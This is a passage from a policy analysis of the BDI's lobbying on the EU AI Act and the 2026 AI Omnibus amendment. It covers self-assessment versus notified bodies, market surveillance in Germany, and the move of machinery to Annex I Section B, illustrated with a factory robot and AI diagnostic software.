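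Tretow's distinction between technical detail and value judgments could also help the BDI. The Commission could check a test method for cameras quickly, under a strict deadline, and spend longer on the standard for bias, which would be easier to defend than a single short deadline for both.

### Self-assessment or an outside test

In its January paper, the BDI asks for much wider use of Module A across all NLF laws. It relies on a provision in Decision 768/2008/EC under which legislators should avoid assessment procedures that are too burdensome for the risks. It proposes an omnibus law that would review every existing requirement for third-party assessment. Where a law makes Module A conditional on harmonised standards, as the Machinery Regulation does, the BDI wants legislators to be able to lift that condition when no standard is cited in the Official Journal.

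The BDI mainly argues that Europe has too few engineers, and that when legislators require more outside assessments, notified bodies hire engineers who would otherwise develop products or work for market surveillance authorities. It adds that without standards, two notified bodies may judge similar products quite differently. This is a good point, because a notified body has no agreed benchmark for a vision model either, so sending the supplier to one does not solve the problem created by the missing standard.

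But an outside tester can still find things the developer missed. The team that trained the robot's vision model probably also chose its test images. If the team forgot to include crouching workers in the training images, it may have forgotten them in the test images too, and the model will pass. A tester who brings different images has a better chance of noticing the problem.

The TÜV association, which represents Germany's testing companies, has long called for mandatory independent tests of high-risk AI. Neither it nor the BDI is neutral on how many tests are necessary, because the TÜV association's members earn money from them and the BDI's members pay for them.

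The proposal to lift the standards condition is the weakest part of the BDI's case on assessment. Part B relies on either an agreed method or an outside assessor, and the BDI would remove the outside assessor where there is no agreed method. The supplier of a new kind of person detector would then design its own test, carry it out and approve the result.

The BDI responds by calling for stronger market surveillance, with better-equipped authorities, EU testing facilities and tougher sanctions for repeat offenders. This would also require engineers. Market surveillance checks products after sale, which may be good enough for a machine whose faults show up as scrap, but the first sign of a fault in a person detector could be an injured worker. The BDI also claims that products have become steadily safer under Module A, but gives no figures.

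In February the BDI also demanded that the "internal control procedure under Article 43(3)" remain free of opt-outs. It did not say who might opt out, but it mentioned companies operating in several member states, so it was probably worried about national exceptions. The European Parliament and Council have since clarified that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a third-party procedure.

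### Whether there are enough notified bodies

The BDI claims that notified bodies for cars, machinery and medical devices are already working at capacity, but offers no numbers. Cars are an odd example, because the AI Act's own conformity assessment never applied to them.

In a statement published by E-HEALTH-COM (2026), BVMed, the German medical technology association, says that 51 notified bodies are designated under the MDR and that nearly all of them are allowed to assess medical software. BVMed concludes that medical devices need no separate designation procedure for AI. However, the number of bodies does not show how long manufacturers wait for an appointment, which is the relevant measure of capacity. Experience with software also does not guarantee experience with machine learning. BVMed itself counts only part of this software as AI, so a body that has checked many dosage calculators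 may never have tested an image classifier.

Still, the figure supports the BDI's proposal for a "gap assessment". If a notified body has already proved that it is independent and understands medical devices, authorities would examine only its AI expertise. Repeating the whole designation would take time, and they would learn little from it. In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU)2024/1689* (2026), its statement on the German implementing bill, the BDI asks Germany to extend existing accreditations in the same way.

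This is harder to reconcile with the BDI's opposition to Annex XIV, a list of codes that specify which kinds of AI a notified body may assess. One code covers systems that process images and video, for example, and another covers text. The BDI wanted to drop the technology codes, at least until the standards are finished, because the codes' boundaries are unclear and they create more work for everyone. But authorities cannot assess a gap without knowing which expertise is missing, and the codes are one way to describe that expertise.

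The BDI is right that the boundaries between the codes are unclear. In the adopted list, the code for systems that learn from their environment excludes anything under the code for emerging technologies, which covers only what no other code covers. A notified body that wants to assess a robot that keeps learning could reasonably ask for either code. Clearer definitions would fix this without dropping the codes.

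### Who should supervise the products in Germany

The BDI's March 2026 statement supports the German government's plan to leave market surveillance of AI in Annex I products with the authorities that already supervise those products. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, would coordinate them and provide AI expertise. The BDI argues that decisions would still draw on knowledge of the product. For example, an inspector who knows robot cells can judge whether a camera is in the right place and can ask the Bundesnetzagentur about the AI model.

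This arrangement can lead authorities to interpret the same law differently, which the BDI also wants to avoid. It therefore wants the coordination centre to issue guidelines that authorities would follow in practice, and the law to settle unclear cases in advance. One of its examples is a car's radar sensor, which can fall under both sections of Annex I. The BDI would make the Federal Motor Transport Authority responsible for it.

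Other parts of the statement are hard to reconcile with the stronger surveillance it called for in January. The BDI wants national authorities to treat sanctions as a secondary task and to enforce the rules pragmatically, in dialogue with those involved. It also criticises letting them decide that an AI system is high-risk when the manufacturer has classified it differently, because this could complicate an already difficult distinction. But under Module A, no outside body checks the classification before sale. If a robot maker wrongly decides that its brake-monitoring software is only a maintenance tool, a market surveillance authority may be the first outsider able to correct it.

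## What the 2026 amendment gave the BDI and what it withheld

The EU was already revising the AI Act when the BDI published its papers in early 2026. The Commission had proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Euronews (2025) expected it to be difficult to pass.

### From proposal to law

The proposal mainly offered industry more time. Parliament went further and voted on 26 March 2026 to merge the two sections of Annex I, so the high-risk duties would no longer have applied directly to AI in products covered by the twelve laws in Section A. Medical Device Network reports that a large majority supported moving medical devices out of Section A.

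The Council presidency, which negotiates for the member states, offered a narrower compromise that would have added a way to switch off AI Act duties that sectoral law already covers. The VDMA, the German association of machine builders, replied that at least machinery had to move to Section B. Companies also lobbied the German government. Siemens Healthineers, a medical technology company, asked the digital ministry in a letter of 21 April to support moving medical device law as well (*Bitte um Unterstützung im Trilog zum AI Act*, 2026).

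The negotiators announced their deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply.

### Machinery moves to Section B

The amendment moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the AI Act therefore no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, but a new article on testing in real-world conditions does.

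These duties are supposed to return through machinery law. Under Article 3 of the amendment, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. They must reflect the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15, along with the AI Act's rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act, and the requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment therefore integrates these duties into machinery law, whereas Holger Lösch had demanded exclusion from the AI Act on behalf of the BDI.

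The arrangement for machinery is also firmer than the one for cars, for which the 2024 Act set no date. But it lacks the safeguard Hacker and colleagues proposed, because machinery does not return to Section A if the Commission misses the deadline.

The Commission has some freedom to decide which requirements are "relevant". It may add only health and safety requirements, so it could easily include a rule that a camera must recognise all workers equally well, but would find it harder to include a rule against discrimination that injures nobody.

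As of August 2026, the Commission had started work on the machinery act, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). Once the Commission adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this to four. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the act by early April 2028. If it waits that long, machine builders will have about four months to prepare, while the BDI says a company needs 12 months to implement a single standard.

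### The products that stay in Section A

Eleven product laws remain in Section A. For these, the new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit an individual AI Act duty if sectoral law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and if the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts naming the AI systems and duties concerned.

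This resembles the clause that lets banks meet AI Act duties through financial law, and it addresses the BDI's complaint about identical duties. It will help less where sectoral law has no equivalent rule. For medical devices, it could therefore plausibly apply to duties on quality management but not to those on training data.

The legislators did not accept the BDI's general claim of duplication. In Recital 37, they state that the AI Act complements the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them". Yet in Recital 42 they concede that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps", which is hard to reconcile with Recital 37. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can fit the AI-specific work into their existing risk and quality systems.

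The amendment slightly narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control. The next paragraph reverses this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

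So the combustion software in a gas appliance can still be a safety component. AI that only saves energy in a lift, and could at worst burn out the motor without endangering anyone, now seems to be outside the definition. (This is not certain, because the definition itself still mentions danger to property.)

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation still define "safety component" differently. The VDMA had asked legislators to drop property from the AI Act's definition and to exclude components that a product needs in order to function, as machinery law does, but they did neither. The new machinery requirements will also apply to AI that is high-risk under the AI Act's definition, so both definitions will be used in machinery law.

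A separate change affects makers of connected devices. If a product needs outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, its AI is no longer high-risk under the product route.

#### Notified bodies and standards

A testing organisation that wants to become a notified body under both the AI Act and a sectoral law can now submit a single application and go through one combined assessment, but only if the sectoral law provides for this. An organisation that already works under several Section A laws has to apply only once for the AI Act. This is close to the BDI's "gap assessment" because authorities must build on existing procedures and avoid unnecessary repetition.

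Existing notified bodies may also assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the AI Act, if authorities have already checked points such as their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 describes this power as lasting 18 months, so it would end six months before the high-risk duties apply to products. Article 43(3) sets the application deadline but no end date for the power. If the recital is right, a body still waiting for designation in spring 2028 could not assess AI products when manufacturers need it to.

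In November 2025, Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents testing companies, told Euronews that many member states had missed the AI Act's August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. Without those authorities, nobody can designate notified bodies under the Act.

The amended Article 43(3) confirms that a manufacturer keeps any choice of conformity assessment procedure that sectoral law offers, even if the product contains high-risk AI. This protects the option of self-assessment under Module A, but it also supports the Commission's view that having this option does not keep AI out of the high-risk category.

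The joint standards for the AI Act and product law are likely to take a while, because under Recital 21 they should build on AI Act standards that the Commission has already cited, and so far it has cited only one.

#### The new dates

The high-risk duties for AI in products now apply from August 2028, 12 months later than before, and those for uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027. A grace period may matter more to some manufacturers than the delay. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design.

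### The BDI's demands and the results

| BDI demand | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Apply the Section B approach to all product laws** | Only machinery moved |
| **Exclude machinery from the AI Act** | No direct high-risk duties, but equivalent requirements due in machinery law by August 2028 |
| **No sectoral rules stricter than the AI Act** | "Consistent" protection for machinery, no explicit upper limit |
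| **A 24-month delay for products, to August 2029** | 12 months, to August 2028 |
| **Self-assessment even when no standard exists** | Not granted; manufacturers keep their choice of procedure, but the standards condition stays |
| **"Gap assessment" for notified bodies** | Largely granted where sectoral law provides for a combined procedure |
| **Drop the technology codes for notified bodies** | Refused |
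| **Delete the fundamental rights impact assessment** | Refused, but organisations may reuse parts of their data protection assessment |

The refusals in the table mostly concern outside checks and fundamental rights. The BDI was most successful where it could point to an existing procedure that would serve the same purpose.

### The factory robot under the new rules

If the vision system that stops the robot arm keeps learning after sale, a notified body has to assess it under the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027. The builder must show that the system is safe, but has no specific duty concerning the people and poses in its training data. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the general health and safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. A camera that fails to detect a worker is therefore still a defect under machinery law.

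From 2 August 2028, if the Commission is on time, the notified body will also check the new AI requirements. The builder will probably have to document its training data and report serious incidents, much as it would have under the AI Act. These duties will be in the Machinery Regulation, and the builder will use one set of definitions for most purposes. Until machinery standards for AI exist, it can follow the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity.

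Moving to Section B could even leave the builder worse off in one respect. The grace period for existing models covers duties under the AI Act, but the new duties will fall under the Machinery Regulation. Unless the Commission includes a similar grace period in the delegated act, a robot model designed in 2026 may have to meet the AI requirements in autumn 2028, while a medical device designed the same year would not.

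The amendment does not close the gap for fixed models that a builder develops only for its own robots. If the AI in those robots is not high-risk, the delegated act will not cover it either.

The outcome for the robot's predictive maintenance software is the same as under the 2024 text, but the new paragraphs in Article 6 make it clearer.

### An AI diagnostic device

Software that marks possible tumours on CT scans must meet the AI Act's full list of duties from 2 August 2028 if it is in a class for which the MDR requires a notified body. The full list applies because the MDR is still in Section A. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence under the MDR and representative training data under the AI Act, and a notified body assesses both in one procedure.

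Several of the reliefs do not help this manufacturer. The narrower definition of "safety component" makes no difference, because the software is itself the medical device and does not have to be a component to be covered. The confirmed choice of procedure does not help either, because medical device makers cannot avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, as Siemens Healthineers told the ministry.

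The new power to limit duplicate duties could help with risk and quality management. In April, the company had argued that another option, a general rule giving priority to the more specific law, would leave the boundary between the two laws unclear until the EU's Court of Justice decided it. The adopted version should be clearer because the Commission has to name the duties. But it will not resolve the different rules on when an update needs a new assessment unless the Commission addresses them too.

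The grace period may benefit diagnostic software only briefly. A manufacturer that sells its first copy in June 2028 can leave the product as it is, but it has to meet all the requirements if it later changes the design significantly, for instance to recognise a new type of tumour. Some manufacturers may therefore put off useful improvements.

The law firm Sidley asks in *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* (2026) whether a surgical robot, which looks like a machine but is sold as a medical device, benefits from the change. It probably does not, because the MDR remains in Section A whatever happens to machinery, and AI in the robot can still be high-risk through the MDR.

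### Why medical devices stayed in Section A

The amendment gives no reason for leaving them there. Recital 42's only justification for moving machinery is the "specific nature" of machines and their sector. One plausible reason is that the Machinery Regulation already had some rules on self-evolving systems, while the MDR had no AI rules. Another is that the Commission had already proposed moving medical devices in a separate law, so negotiators could leave the question for later.

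That proposal, the European Commission's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2025), would revise the MDR and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, and move both to Section B. The law firm Gleiss Lutz expects that very little of the AI Act would then apply to these devices. In E-HEALTH-COM, the electrical industry association ZVEI welcomes the proposal because the MDR would then describe the entire assessment procedure for AI devices.

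According to BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), the revision would allow the Commission to add AI requirements to the MDR's list of safety requirements. For machinery, the Commission must do this by a fixed date. Without a similar obligation for medical devices, they could leave Section A well before any AI requirements replaced the old ones. Siemens Healthineers suggested a 24-month limit for adding them. BVMed wants the Commission to add only requirements that the MDR does not already cover.

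On 3 December 2026 Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the revision, Pharmazeutische Zeitung reported. The TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The warning suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text before the revision can become law. Until they do, manufacturers of diagnostic software have to prepare for AI Act duties that are due to start in August 2028 without knowing whether those duties will still apply to them.

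### Reactions to the deal

The BDI welcomed "concrete relief" in *AI Act Omnibus*, its article on the May agreement, but said many sectors still faced overlapping requirements. It expected the actual relief to depend on how the Commission and others put the new rules into practice. It also claimed that AI covered by the Machinery Regulation would no longer automatically count as high-risk. That is misleading, because Article 6(1) still classifies such AI, and the Commission needs that classification to decide which machines the new requirements cover. The amendment changed which law will contain the duties.

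The VDMA had warned that a halfway solution might create even more confusion, and said it would rather keep the original rules. Its undated paper responds to the presidency's compromise proposal, so it must predate the deal of 7 May. Legislators then granted the association's main demand by moving machinery, but kept the provision for new health and safety requirements, which the VDMA had wanted to leave out. Whether its members got a halfway solution will depend largely on the delegated act.

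DIGITALEUROPE called the machinery decision a major win but complained that legislators had left medical technology behind. The German digital association Bitkom (2026) wanted the same approach for medical devices and radio equipment. DIGITALEUROPE argues that companies no longer launch new medical devices in the EU first and that the AI Act will widen the gap. But the AI Act's high-risk duties had not started to apply by May 2026, so they cannot be the direct cause if companies had already stopped launching in the EU first by then. Siemens Healthineers mentions certification times of 12 to 24 months under existing medical device law, which seems a likelier explanation.

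industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, objected to the machinery decision, insisting that it was "not a technical adjustment". Before the deal, it had asked for evidence that Section A placed a disproportionate burden on machine builders, a fair request given how weak the published cost estimates are.

Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, describe a forklift with AI emergency braking that fails to recognise a colleague. Nobody can find out why, because the system kept no record. They argue that the deal leaves such safeguards unsettled until August 2028 and that standards cannot replace a legal duty.

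Their point about timing is weaker than it looks, because the AI Act's duties for other products also start in August 2028. Under the new timetable, a forklift would not have been subject to them any earlier if machinery had stayed in Section A. They also overlook the Machinery Regulation's existing rules on self-evolving systems, which include some record-keeping. Their stronger objection is that, for workers, the amendment replaced duties already written into law with duties the Commission has yet to write. If the Commission is late or leaves something out, no AI Act duty will apply instead.

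In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo argues that a later deadline does not help a company if the standard it needs is still missing by then, and that a combined assessment only works if enough notified bodies are qualified under both laws. This criticism is fair for makers of diagnostic software. It fits machinery less well, and Raposo does not discuss the move to Section B, which changed the law that machine builders have to follow.
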